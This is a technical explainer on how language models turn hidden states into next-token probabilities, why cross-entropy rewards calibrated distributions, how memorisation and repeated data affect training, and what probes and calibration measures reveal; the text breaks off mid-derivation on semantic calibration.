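# Why language models learn probability distributions over the next word, and what that implies about their internal representations

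## What does a language model output, and how is it trained?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each word that might come next. Large language models, such as GPT, Claude and Llama, are neural networks, which perform long series of calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by running the network over a large amount of text and repeatedly making small adjustments that raise the probability of the word that actually follows. Developers don't program in facts or arithmetic, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that a network can learn some of both, because text contains sentences like "The square root of 4 is 2", where predicting the last word takes more than grammar.

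### From text to a list of scores

Language models work on tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives "un", "der" and "stand" as examples of fragments that may each be a token. Fragments allow a fixed list of tokens, called the vocabulary, to cover rare words and compounds that no list of whole words would contain. The model predicts each token from the tokens before it, which are called the context.

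Older language models used tables of counts. An n-gram model uses only the previous n−1 tokens, and predicts the next one from how often each token followed them in the training text. The tables grow quickly with n. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples, most of which no collection of text contains. A neural network calculates its predictions instead of looking them up in a table, and can use contexts of many thousands of tokens.

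Suppose the context is "The cat sat on the" and each word is one token. The network first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. Each layer computes a new vector for every position in the text, and a mechanism called attention lets the vector at one position draw on those at earlier positions but not later ones (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). These new vectors are called hidden states, and the space they lie in is the latent space. The network makes its prediction from the last layer's hidden state at the last position. In the example, that position holds the second "the", which has little meaning by itself, but its hidden state can include information about the cat and the sitting.

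One matrix remains, the readout, which many papers call the unembedding. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary. To score a token, the network takes the dot product of the hidden state and that token's row, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, write this as

ℓᵥ = h · wᵥ

where h is the hidden state, wᵥ the row for token v, and ℓᵥ the score, or logit. Everything the network has computed about the context has to pass through h to affect the next token.

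### From scores to probabilities

Logits can be negative and add up to nothing in particular. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(ℓᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(ℓᵤ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Pretend that the vocabulary has only three tokens, "mat", "floor" and "roof", and that their logits are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials add up to 11.107, which gives the probabilities below. The last two columns belong to training, and the next part explains them.

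| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| floor | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 1.41 | 2.03 |
| roof | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 2.41 | 3.47 |

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 produce the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, and each extra point of difference multiplies the odds between two tokens by e. Softmax also never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, however absurd the token would be in context. A real model computes a probability for each of tens of thousands of tokens, and this next-token distribution is its entire output. Choosing a token from it, such as "mat", is a separate step.

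### The loss

At each position in the training text, the model computes a distribution over the next token from the tokens so far. The correct answer is the token that actually comes next in the text, and the loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the next token is "mat" and 2.41 if it is "roof". The loss is zero if the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

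The loss is measured in nats if it uses natural logarithms and in bits if it uses base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. When the average loss falls by one bit, or about 0.69 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the actual tokens doubles.

At the next position, the network receives the real token from the text, not its own guess. The cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over many positions. For every weight, gradient descent computes which direction of change would reduce this average and takes a small step that way. In the readout, as He and colleagues describe it, each loss pulls the row of the token that came next toward the hidden state and pushes all the other rows away.

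Averages matter here because the same context can have several continuations. Suppose that, in the process that produced the training text (the corpus distribution), "The cat sat on the" continues with "mat" half the time, "floor" 30% of the time and "roof" 20% of the time. Call these true probabilities P and the model's probabilities Q. Three quantities describe how the model fares:

- Entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x), is the average loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Here it is 1.030 nats.
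- Cross-entropy, H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log Q(x), is the average loss of the model. Here it is 1.108 nats.
- KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)], is the extra loss from predicting with Q when the truth is P. Here it is 0.078 nats.

The cross-entropy H(P, Q) always equals the entropy H(P) plus the KL divergence KL(P ‖ Q). Training cannot reduce the entropy, which comes from the variety of the text itself. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the true probabilities give the lowest loss. In practice, nobody knows P for human language. Developers can measure the cross-entropy on samples of text, but they cannot tell how much of it is entropy and how much is the model's error.

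Training a language model by minimising the summed negative log-probability of a set of text samples is maximum likelihood estimation (*Unraveling Syntax*, 2025). This means choosing the weights that make the observed text most probable.

### From one token to a whole text

A model that predicts one token at a time also assigns a probability to every longer continuation. This follows from the chain rule of probability:

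p(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁, …, x_L₋₁)

Each factor is a next-token probability, with the vertical bar standing for "given". If the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.665, and gives "and" a probability of 0.2 after "mat", the continuation "mat and" has a probability of 0.665 × 0.2 = 0.133. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the total loss over a text is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole text. The total loss therefore measures how well the model fits complete texts, even though training scores one token at a time. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) uses this relationship between loss and probability to connect prediction with the length of a compressed file.

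The vocabulary includes a special token that marks the end of a text, and *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) writes that token's probability as one more factor in the product. Without some such condition, part of the probability could go to texts that never end. The same string of letters can also be split into tokens in many ways, and a model usually gives every split some probability. The product for the usual split therefore leaves out the probability of the others. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023) notes that summing over all the splits is typically intractable, because their number grows exponentially.

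A program generates text from a model by sampling. It draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the context, and runs the model again, repeating until it draws the end token. In the cat example, 1,000 draws would produce "mat" about 665 times and "roof" about 90 times. Whole continuations also appear in proportion to their chain-rule probabilities, so about 133 runs in 1,000 would begin "mat and". Jurafsky and Martin trace the idea to Claude Shannon in 1948, long before neural language models.

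Plain sampling can produce strange sentences because, although each odd token is improbable, there are so many of them that one turns up fairly often. Always taking the most probable token, known as greedy decoding, avoids this but produces generic and repetitive text. A common compromise is to divide all the logits by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the example probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016; at 2, they become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The words a user sees may therefore come from a sharper distribution than the one the model learned.

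### Base models and post-trained models

A model trained only in this way is called a base model. It continues text, and the continuation is not always helpful. Given an exam question, a base model may well produce another question instead of an answer, because in exam papers one question often follows another.

Developers turn base models into assistants through further training, called post-training. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the cross-entropy loss but applies it to a collection of instructions and good responses. They then change the objective, training the model to favour whichever of two responses people or other models judged better. They often do this by reinforcement learning, in which responses receive a numerical reward. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an openly documented model family whose base model is trained in three stages, followed by fine-tuning,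 preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

A base model's distribution estimates how text in its corpus continues. After further training with rewards, a high probability may mean only that the training favoured a response. Results on the calibration of base models (whether things given 70% probability happen 70% of the time) therefore may not apply to models trained this way.

It is less obvious how much post-training changes the model internally. One influential view is that it adds little knowledge and mainly teaches format and style. Testing this view requires a way to examine hidden states without relying on the model's answers.

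### Probes, and what they cannot show

Researchers usually study hidden states with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the hidden state. They run the model on sentences with known labels, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, and record the hidden states. They then train the probe on some of these states and test it on the rest. The most common kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and compares it with a threshold. If the probe predicts the property accurately on new sentences, the property can be read from the hidden state.

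He et al. used probes to study prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where "are" is correct even though the nearest noun is singular. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public snapshots from throughout its training, a probe on the hidden states could identify whether the subject was singular or plural almost perfectly after about 0.4% of training. The model's readout could not yet use this information, and its choice between the singular and plural verb was still no better than chance.

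The main limit of this method is that a probe's success does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds, because researchers train the probe separately from the model (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). Belinkov reviews experiments that support this. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task, but probes could still learn to read it from the hidden states. Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as parts of speech from a language model's hidden states. Erasing a property that probes had read with high accuracy did not necessarily make the model much worse at predicting words.

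Current models show the same gap. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, gave models that accept images a picture and a yes-or-no question, such as whether it contained a blue sphere. Linear probes recovered the colours and number of the other objects with near-ceiling accuracy, though the question wasn't about them. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer found the right answer in 74% of the trials the model got wrong, where chance was about 2%. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Probes could tell true from false negated statements at or near ceiling in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect the difference. Post-training corrected those answers, but it made answers worse on average when the task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text, even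 though probes separated the two kinds of text well. Laubrock's results are decent support for the view that post-training mostly changes how a model uses information it already has, although some of the changes Laubrock traced began in early layers, well before the readout.

A failed probe is not conclusive either. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf that covered 72 combinations of task and model. In 5 of them, three decoding methods, including a two-layer probe, could not recover the answer from the hidden states, yet adding a certain vector to those states steered the output.

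To get evidence that a model uses some information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. In another experiment that Belinkov reviews, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's hidden states, and the model then did better on sentences that test agreement.

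## Why does the loss reward a distribution and not a single best guess?

The softmax makes a language model output a distribution over tokens even before training, but those initial probabilities are close to arbitrary. The cross-entropy loss pushes them toward the frequencies with which tokens follow a context. Under a different loss, the same network could learn to put nearly all the probability on one token.

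Suppose that "She poured herself a cup of" continues with "tea" 70% of the time, "coffee" 20% and "cocoa" 10%. The table compares four predictions a model could make. It shows the log loss (another name for cross-entropy loss) in nats, and the Brier loss, an alternative discussed below.

| Prediction (tea, coffee, cocoa) | Average log loss | Average Brier loss | Wrong top guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
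| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.460 | 30% |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.525 | 30% |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 0.600 | 30% |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 30% |

"Tea" is the top guess in every row, so a loss that counted only whether the top guess was right would be the same for all four predictions. The log loss differs between them and is lowest for the prediction that matches the true probabilities.

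### Why the true probabilities give the lowest loss

The same holds for any true probabilities P and any prediction Q. Adding and subtracting the same term splits the cross-entropy into the entropy, which doesn't depend on the model, and the KL divergence:

−Σ P(x) log Q(x) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

To show that the KL divergence is never negative, we need only one fact about natural logarithms: ln z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Setting z to Q(x)/P(x) gives

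−KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln [Q(x) / P(x)] ≤ Σ P(x) [Q(x) / P(x) − 1] = Σ Q(x) − Σ P(x) ≤ 0

where the sums run over the tokens that can actually occur. KL divergence is therefore zero or more, and it is zero only if Q(x) equals P(x) for every token. In the example, the overconfident prediction costs 0.97 nats, of which 0.80 is entropy and 0.17 is the penalty for being wrong about the probabilities. Certainty costs an infinite amount because 30% of the time the model has given a probability of zero to the token that comes next. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but a model that gave "coffee" and "cocoa" a probability of one in a million each would still have an average loss of about 4.1 nats.

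The training loss averages over many contexts, and the argument applies to each one separately. A flexible enough model therefore minimises the loss by matching the true distribution in every context. It then also gives the right probability to every complete text, by the chain rule.

### What happens at each training step

Training never shows the model the number 0.7. It shows "tea" on some occasions and "coffee" or "cocoa" on others. To see how single tokens can teach a probability, write the loss in terms of the logits. If the next token is x, the loss is −ℓₓ + ln Σᵤ exp(ℓᵤ), and its derivative with respect to the logit of token v is

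∂L/∂ℓᵥ = p(v) − 1 if v came next, and p(v) if it did not.

The gradient of the loss with respect to a word's logit is the word's predicted probability minus 1 if the word came next, and minus 0 otherwise. Gradient descent moves the logit in the opposite direction. If "tea" comes next 70% of the time but the model gives it a probability of 0.9, each "tea" in the text raises its logit by a step proportional to 0.1, and each "coffee" or "cocoa" lowers it by a step proportional to 0.9. The average change is proportional to 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = −0.20, so the predicted probability falls. At a probability of 0.7, the average increase (0.7 × 0.3) and the average decrease (0.3 × 0.7) cancel.

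Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, derive the same rule for a whole corpus, weighting each context by how often it occurs. They also identify a reason gradient descent may not reach the true distribution, even though the loss is lowest there. The gradient has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, but to reach the rest of the network it must pass back through the readout, which reduces it to the far fewer entries of a hidden state. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, this step removed 95–99% of the gradient's size. To show the possible harm, they invented a trivial language in which each text repeats one symbol. A transformer can represent this language almost perfectly, but with a vocabulary of 131,072 symbols, their model failed to learn it properly at any learning rate they tried, even though each symbol had appeared roughly 300 times in the training data.

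### Proper scoring rules

Statisticians studied the same problem long before language models, because they wanted to reward weather forecasters for giving their honest probabilities. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. Let S(Q, P) be the average score of forecast Q when the true probabilities are P. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if no forecast has a higher average score than P itself, so that S(P, P) ≥ S(Q, P) for every Q. The rule is strictly proper if only P reaches the maximum. A loss is a score with the sign reversed, and the proof above shows that log loss is strictly proper.

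Counting correct top guesses is proper but not strictly proper, because the honest forecast scores the same as every other forecast that has "tea" on top. Some natural-looking rules are not proper at all, such as rewarding the forecaster with the probability they gave to whatever happened. In the example, the honest forecast would then score 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54 on average, while certainty about "tea" would score 0.70. A language model trained this way would learn to make a single best guess, even though it would still have a softmax at the end.

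The best-known alternative to log loss is the Brier loss. It compares the forecast with a list that has a 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others, and adds up the squared differences. The Brier loss is also strictly proper. Its average exceeds the minimum by the squared distance between forecast and truth, Σ (Q(x) − P(x))², so the penalty for an error is limited. In the table, certainty and the timid forecast of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have the same Brier loss, while the log loss of certainty is infinite. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the log score.

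The log loss and the Brier loss also differ in locality. A rule is local if the score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Suppose the model gave "tea" 0.7 and "tea" comes next. The log loss is 0.36 however the model divided the remaining 0.3. The Brier loss is 0.14 if the model gave two other words 0.2 and 0.1, but 0.18 if it gave all 0.3 to one word. According to Gneiting and Raftery, Bernardo proved in 1979 that under some regularity conditions every proper local rule is a version of the log score.

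A short calculation shows why. Suppose the score is f(Q(x)) for some smooth function f, so that the average score is Σ P(x) f(Q(x)). If this is highest at Q = P, then moving a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another can't change it, which requires P(x) f′(P(x)) to be the same for every outcome. With three or more outcomes, almost any two probabilities can occur together, so z f′(z) must equal some constant a for every z. That leaves only f(z) = a log z plus a constant. (With two outcomes, the probability of one fixes the other, and the Brier score counts as local too.)

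Locality makes the log score practical for whole texts, because it needs only the probability of the text that exists. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that the Brier score would require a sum over every possible text, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. They got around this by applying other rules to one token at a time. They reported that replacing the log loss with the Brier score or the spherical score (another strictly proper rule, based on the angle between forecast and truth) substantially improved generated text, including when they fine-tuned Llama models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Losses other than cross-entropy can therefore also teach a model a distribution.

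The log score is unusually strict about rare tokens, though. Shao and colleagues give an example in which one outcome has a probability of 0.901 and 99 others have 0.001 each. A forecast that assigns the 99 rare outcomes zero probability loses about 0.01 points under the Brier score and 0.0001 under the spherical score, but its loss under the log score is infinite. Critics consider this a fault, because tiny changes in a forecast can have huge effects on its score. But most tokens in a language model's vocabulary are improbable most of the time, so this sensitivity strongly rewards getting the small probabilities right.

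### The puzzle of single continuations

The proof compares the model with the true probabilities, but developers only have a finite collection of text. On that text, the loss is lowest when the model matches the empirical distribution, which is how frequently each token followed each context. For short contexts, these frequencies can be close to the true probabilities. *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024) gives "The United" as an example of a context that occurs many times with different next tokens. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on simplified children's stories with about 3,050 contexts, only about 400 of them distinct. Its loss came within about 0.0001 of the entropy of the empirical distribution, which is the lowest loss possible on that text.

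The number of possible sequences grows so quickly with length, however, that the same long context is very unlikely to appear twice with different next tokens (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026, *Structure Before Collapse*). If a context occurs only once, its empirical distribution gives a probability of 1 to the token that followed, and so has zero entropy. A model could therefore reach a training loss near zero by memorising the corpus and predicting every token with near certainty (a one-hot prediction).

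Such a model would do badly on new text. If it had seen our sentence about the cup once, followed by "tea", and gave "tea" a probability of 0.999, its average loss over new occurrences would be about 2.3 nats, compared with 0.80 for a model that predicted the true probabilities. But training doesn't measure the loss on new text, so the objective, taken literally, favours memorisation. Something else has to explain why language models learn graded probabilities.

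Much of the explanation is that a neural network doesn't have a separate entry for each context. The same weights compute every hidden state, and contexts that resemble each other tend to get similar hidden states. Suppose ten different contexts, each occurring once, had exactly the same hidden state. The model would have to make the same prediction for all of them. If seven continued with "tea", two with "coffee" and one with "cocoa", the prediction with the lowest total loss would assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, by the same proof as before, even though each context had only one observed continuation.

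Real hidden states are rarely identical, but similar ones usually produce similar predictions. The difference between two contexts' logits for a token is the dot product of that token's readout row with the difference between the hidden states. If the states are close, the model can make opposite confident predictions for them only if it uses very large weights or moves the states apart. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) assumes in its mathematical model of text that words with similar meanings lie near each other, so the probabilities that follow them are similar.

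There is good evidence that models do generalise across long contexts. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) measured how the loss of four open models changed as they received more of the preceding text. The loss was still falling beyond 1,000 tokens. Contexts of that length are almost all unique, so a model that learned only from exact repetitions would have gained nothing from them.

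Zhao and colleagues studied the competition between pooling and memorisation in models trained on small artificial languages. One language had 800 examples, each consisting of a unique number, a shade of a colour and a variety of a shape, and the model had to predict a label such as "red circle". Each context had only one label, and nothing in the labels indicated that a red circle is more like a red square than a blue star. After 30 passes through the data, the models' hidden states were still grouped by shared colour and shape. After 10,000 passes, the grouping had weakened and the states were moving toward equal distances between all the labels. The largest models showed both effects most strongly. Even a much simpler model, which adds up word vectors and has no attention, went through the same two stages.

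These results support the view that gradient descent finds shared features before it fits individual examples, but they don't show that pooling leads to the right probabilities. In the colour-and-shape language, the input fully determines the label, so there were no frequencies to learn. The experiments also used many passes over the same data, and the paper leaves open what happens when every example is new. It adds that real documents also contain short contexts near the beginning, where several continuations are common, and that learning from these might help with long contexts.

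### Limited capacity and few passes

Memorising a corpus also requires enough weights to store it. A model with 8 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens sees nearly 2,000 tokens per weight, far too many to store one by one. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) gives a limit for the related task of fitting arbitrary next-token distributions. A model can do this for at most as many contexts as its number of weights divided by one less than the vocabulary size. With 7 billion weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limit is about 140,000 contexts.

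Remembering one token for each context takes much less capacity than storing a distribution, so this limit restricts memorisation less than it seems to. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) calculated in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that a context with k equally likely continuations uses about k times as much of the readout's capacity as a context with one. If the model had to handle every context separately, a shortage of capacity would favour confident predictions. But a model that can't store every context has to treat many of them alike, so the shortage favours graded predictions.

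The number of passes over the data probably matters most. Developers often train large models on most of their text only once. The model then predicts each piece of text before training on it, so apart from duplicated passages, every loss is measured on new text. The average gradient therefore points toward the corpus distribution, and memorising a sentence brings no benefit if the sentence never recurs. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that with massive datasets, minimising the training loss is effectively the same as minimising the loss on new data. When a passage does recur, as a famous quotation does, a confident prediction is usually correct anyway.

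Learning a distribution from single tokens is slow when there are many possible continuations. Zucchet and colleagues analysed a readout with fixed hidden states and found that sampled tokens move the logits along the same average path as the full probabilities would, with random scatter around it. The speed depends on k. Early in training, the KL divergence is roughly

log(V/k) − t/k

where V is the vocabulary size and t the training time. A context with 100 equally likely continuations improves at first a hundred times more slowly than a context with one. Random scatter also adds more to the final loss as k grows, although this effect levels off. Zucchet and colleagues report the same pattern in language models trained on real text, so we should expect a model's probabilities to be least accurate where the text is most open-ended.

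### What happens when the data repeats

If single-pass training protects against memorisation, many passes should bring it back, and experiments confirm this. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) trained transformers repeatedly on fixed samples of web text. The training loss kept falling, but the loss on text held out from training reached its minimum after about 9 to 14 passes (epochs) and then rose. Larger models reached the minimum earlier, as expected if spare capacity makes memorisation easier. Averaging the logits of several separately trained models reduced the later rise, which suggests that part of the overfitting differs between models.

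Repeating the training data a few times does little harm. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) found no overfitting when models trained on the same data 4 times, but clear overfitting at 128. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model trained on a fortieth of the recommended amount of text for its size performed best after 16 of 100 passes, and its final loss was much higher than its loss after one pass.

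Small datasets can produce much larger effects. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) trained a model with 336 million weights on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Held-out loss fell to a low of 4.89 nats after about five passes through the data, then rose to 7.61 by the 32nd. By then, the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gave to the actual next token had fallen to about a fifteenth of its best value. Randomly replacing some tokens during training, which makes the text harder to memorise, limited the final loss to 6.87. Each setting was run only once, but the effects are large.

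Training that worsens a model's probabilities can still improve its performance on tasks that need one good answer. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), an Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights trained repeatedly on a small set of worked solutions. Its training loss approached zero, its predictions became more confident, and its loss on held-out solutions rose substantially. Its accuracy on reasoning tests nevertheless improved with every increase in the number of passes through the solutions.

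### What the probabilities are probabilities of

When training goes well, the model approximates the distribution of text in its training corpus. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the probability of a sequence of words as how likely it is to occur as a passage of the language. In practice, the "language" is whatever text the developers collected, so the correct probabilities change if they add more computer code or remove more spam. The corpus includes encyclopedias and textbooks, but also novels, jokes, lies and mistakes.

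We can think of each document as coming from a particular kind of source, such as a careful author or a careless one. The next-token distribution is then a mixture:

p(next | context) = Σ_z p(z | context) × p(next | context, z)

where z stands for the kind of source. Imagine that "The capital of Australia is" always continues with "Canberra" or "Sydney". Careful authors write 80% of the documents and choose "Canberra" 99% of the time. Careless authors write the other 20% and choose it 54% of the time. The lowest loss comes from giving "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.90.

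Now suppose the document already contains a geographical mistake, of a kind found in 2% of careful authors' documents and 20% of careless authors'. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the author is careless rises from 20% to 71%, and the best prediction for "Canberra" drops to 0.67. This is a correct estimate of how likely this author is to write "Canberra" next, and the model can remain just as certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

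A token's probability also depends on how people phrase things. Even in a corpus with no errors, some of the probability would go to "a" instead of "Canberra", because some authors would write that the capital of Australia is a planned city.

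## Why are the probabilities of a base model calibrated?

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it uses. We have some reason to expect a language model to be calibrated, because the true probabilities are calibrated and have the lowest loss. But no real model has learned the true probabilities of text, and an imperfect model could in principle be miscalibrated. Base models are nevertheless close to calibrated in many tests.

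### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, researchers group a model's predictions by probability and count how often the predictions in each group come true. A reliability diagram plots the results, with predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal, an overconfident model's curve below it, and an underconfident model's curve above it.

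The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It divides the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Imagine a model that answers 1,000 questions. It is 90% confident on 500 of them and gets 85% right, 70% confident on 300 and gets 60% right, and 50% confident on 200 and gets half right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.055.

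Because the expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins, a tiny change in a prediction can move it into another bin and make the ECE jump. Opposite errors within a bin also cancel out. Smoothed versions of the ECE avoid bin edges by averaging over nearby probabilities.

A forecaster can have a low calibration error without knowing much. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is perfectly calibrated and nearly useless. A better forecaster might say 60% on half the days and 0% on the other half, and also be perfectly calibrated, but with an average log loss of 0.34 nats instead of 0.61. Similarly, a language model that ignored the context and always gave each token its overall frequency in the corpus would be calibrated but would write gibberish.

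### Why an imperfect model can be calibrated

Minimising a proper loss, such as cross-entropy, doesn't guarantee calibrated predictions, contrary to popular belief. Błasiok and colleagues show this with an example that uses logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a two-outcome softmax. Half the cases have the label 0 and an input x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have the label 1 and an x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can only produce a smooth S-shaped curve, so it can't match these steps. The curve with the lowest loss predicts about 79% at x = 0.9, where the true probability is 50%. A constant prediction of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss would be higher.

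Logistic regression fails here because it can't make a simple correction to its own output. Such a correction is a function κ that replaces each predicted probability v with another probability κ(v). Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such function lowers its average loss. The proof considers all the cases in which the model predicts v. If the event happens in a fraction v of them, then v is already the best single prediction for those cases, because the loss is proper. If the event happens in some other fraction, replacing v with that fraction lowers the loss.

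For example, suppose a model is 70% confident in each of its answers to a set of questions, but only 60% of them are right. Its average loss for predicting whether an answer is right is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats. Lowering its confidence to 60% reduces this loss by about 0.023 nats, to 0.673, without the model learning anything new about any question.

The possible reduction in loss shrinks quickly as calibration errors get smaller. If a model is 70% confident and right 65% of the time, correcting its confidence would reduce the loss by only about 0.006 nats. The loss therefore penalizes large calibration errors but penalizes small ones very little.

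We can't expect a neural network to apply every possible κ, since some of them jump about wildly. Błasiok and colleagues therefore also prove a version for smooth corrections. For yes-or-no predictions with the log loss, they allow a correction to shift the logit by up to 4, as long as the shift changes no faster than the logit itself. Let G be the most that such a correction can save, in nats, and let E be a smoothed calibration error. (E is the largest possible average of (y − f) × η, where y is the outcome, f is the prediction, and η is a slowly varying function of the logit with values between −1 and 1.) Then

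2E² ≤ G ≤ 4E

A model is nearly calibrated if and only if no smooth correction reduces its loss much. In the 70%/60% example, E is 0.1, so the theorem implies that a smooth correction can reduce the loss by at least 0.02 nats. The actual reduction is 0.023 nats, just above this minimum.

A model can therefore be calibrated while its loss is still far above that of the best possible predictor. It only has to be locally optimal, in the sense that simple adjustments to its outputs wouldn't help. This condition is much easier to believe of a real network than global optimality, though nobody has proved that trained networks meet it. Błasiok and colleagues offer several reasons to expect it:

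- A deep network could apply a simple correction with a few extra layers, so if a correction would noticeably improve a state-of-the-art model, its developers would probably have found the improvement by enlarging the model or training it longer.
- Gradient descent may find such corrections by itself, because they require only a simple change to the function that the network computes. Błasiok and colleagues call this speculative.
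- If training behaves like minimising the loss plus a penalty for complexity, and a smooth correction adds only a little complexity, the result is provably close to calibrated. Whether training does behave this way is an open question.

All of these reasons concern the loss on new text, so they don't cover networks that have memorised their training data. Many older image classifiers had memorised theirs and were badly overconfident. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this memorisation is why calibration varies so much among image classifiers and so little among base language models. Developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often continue training while the held-out loss rises, but developers of language models watch the held-out loss and stop before it rises.

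*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies a similar argument to whole responses. It considers multiplying the probabilities of all responses whose probability is above a certain threshold by the same factor, then rescaling so that the total is 1. If a factor slightly different from 1 would lower the loss, the model isn't at a local minimum. This gives a weaker kind of calibration than a low ECE, because it involves only one threshold.

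### From tokens to answers

In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single token, such as "B", so the model's probability for that token can be used directly as its confidence. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be phrased in different ways. A model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and, as in the Canberra example, phrasing affects the probability of each string. It seems that a model could have accurate next-token probabilities almost everywhere and still have no meaningful confidence in "Paris" as an answer.

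Nakkiran and colleagues handle this by grouping responses with the same meaning. They use a function B, which takes a question and a response and returns the group the response belongs to. The model's probability for a group is the sum of its probabilities for all the strings in it:

π(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all responses z with B(x, z) = k

where x is the question and k the group. In practice, nobody can add up so many strings, so the researchers sample responses and count them. If 35 of 50 responses mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the model's answer is Paris and its semantic confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if, among all the questions on which its semantic confidence is 70%, its most common answer is right 70% of the time, and so on for other levels. The definition works for any grouping, including ones that have nothing to do with meaning, and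 the general property is called B-calibration.

It's surprising that base models should have this property. The training loss scores tokens, and nothing in it mentions groups of answers with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the property by extending the argument about corrections. Suppose a model has confidence c in its top answer and this answer is right in a fraction a of cases. We can adjust the model by multiplying the probability of every string in the top group by e^τ, for some number τ, and rescaling. The average loss then changes by

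−aτ + ln(1 − c + c·e^τ)

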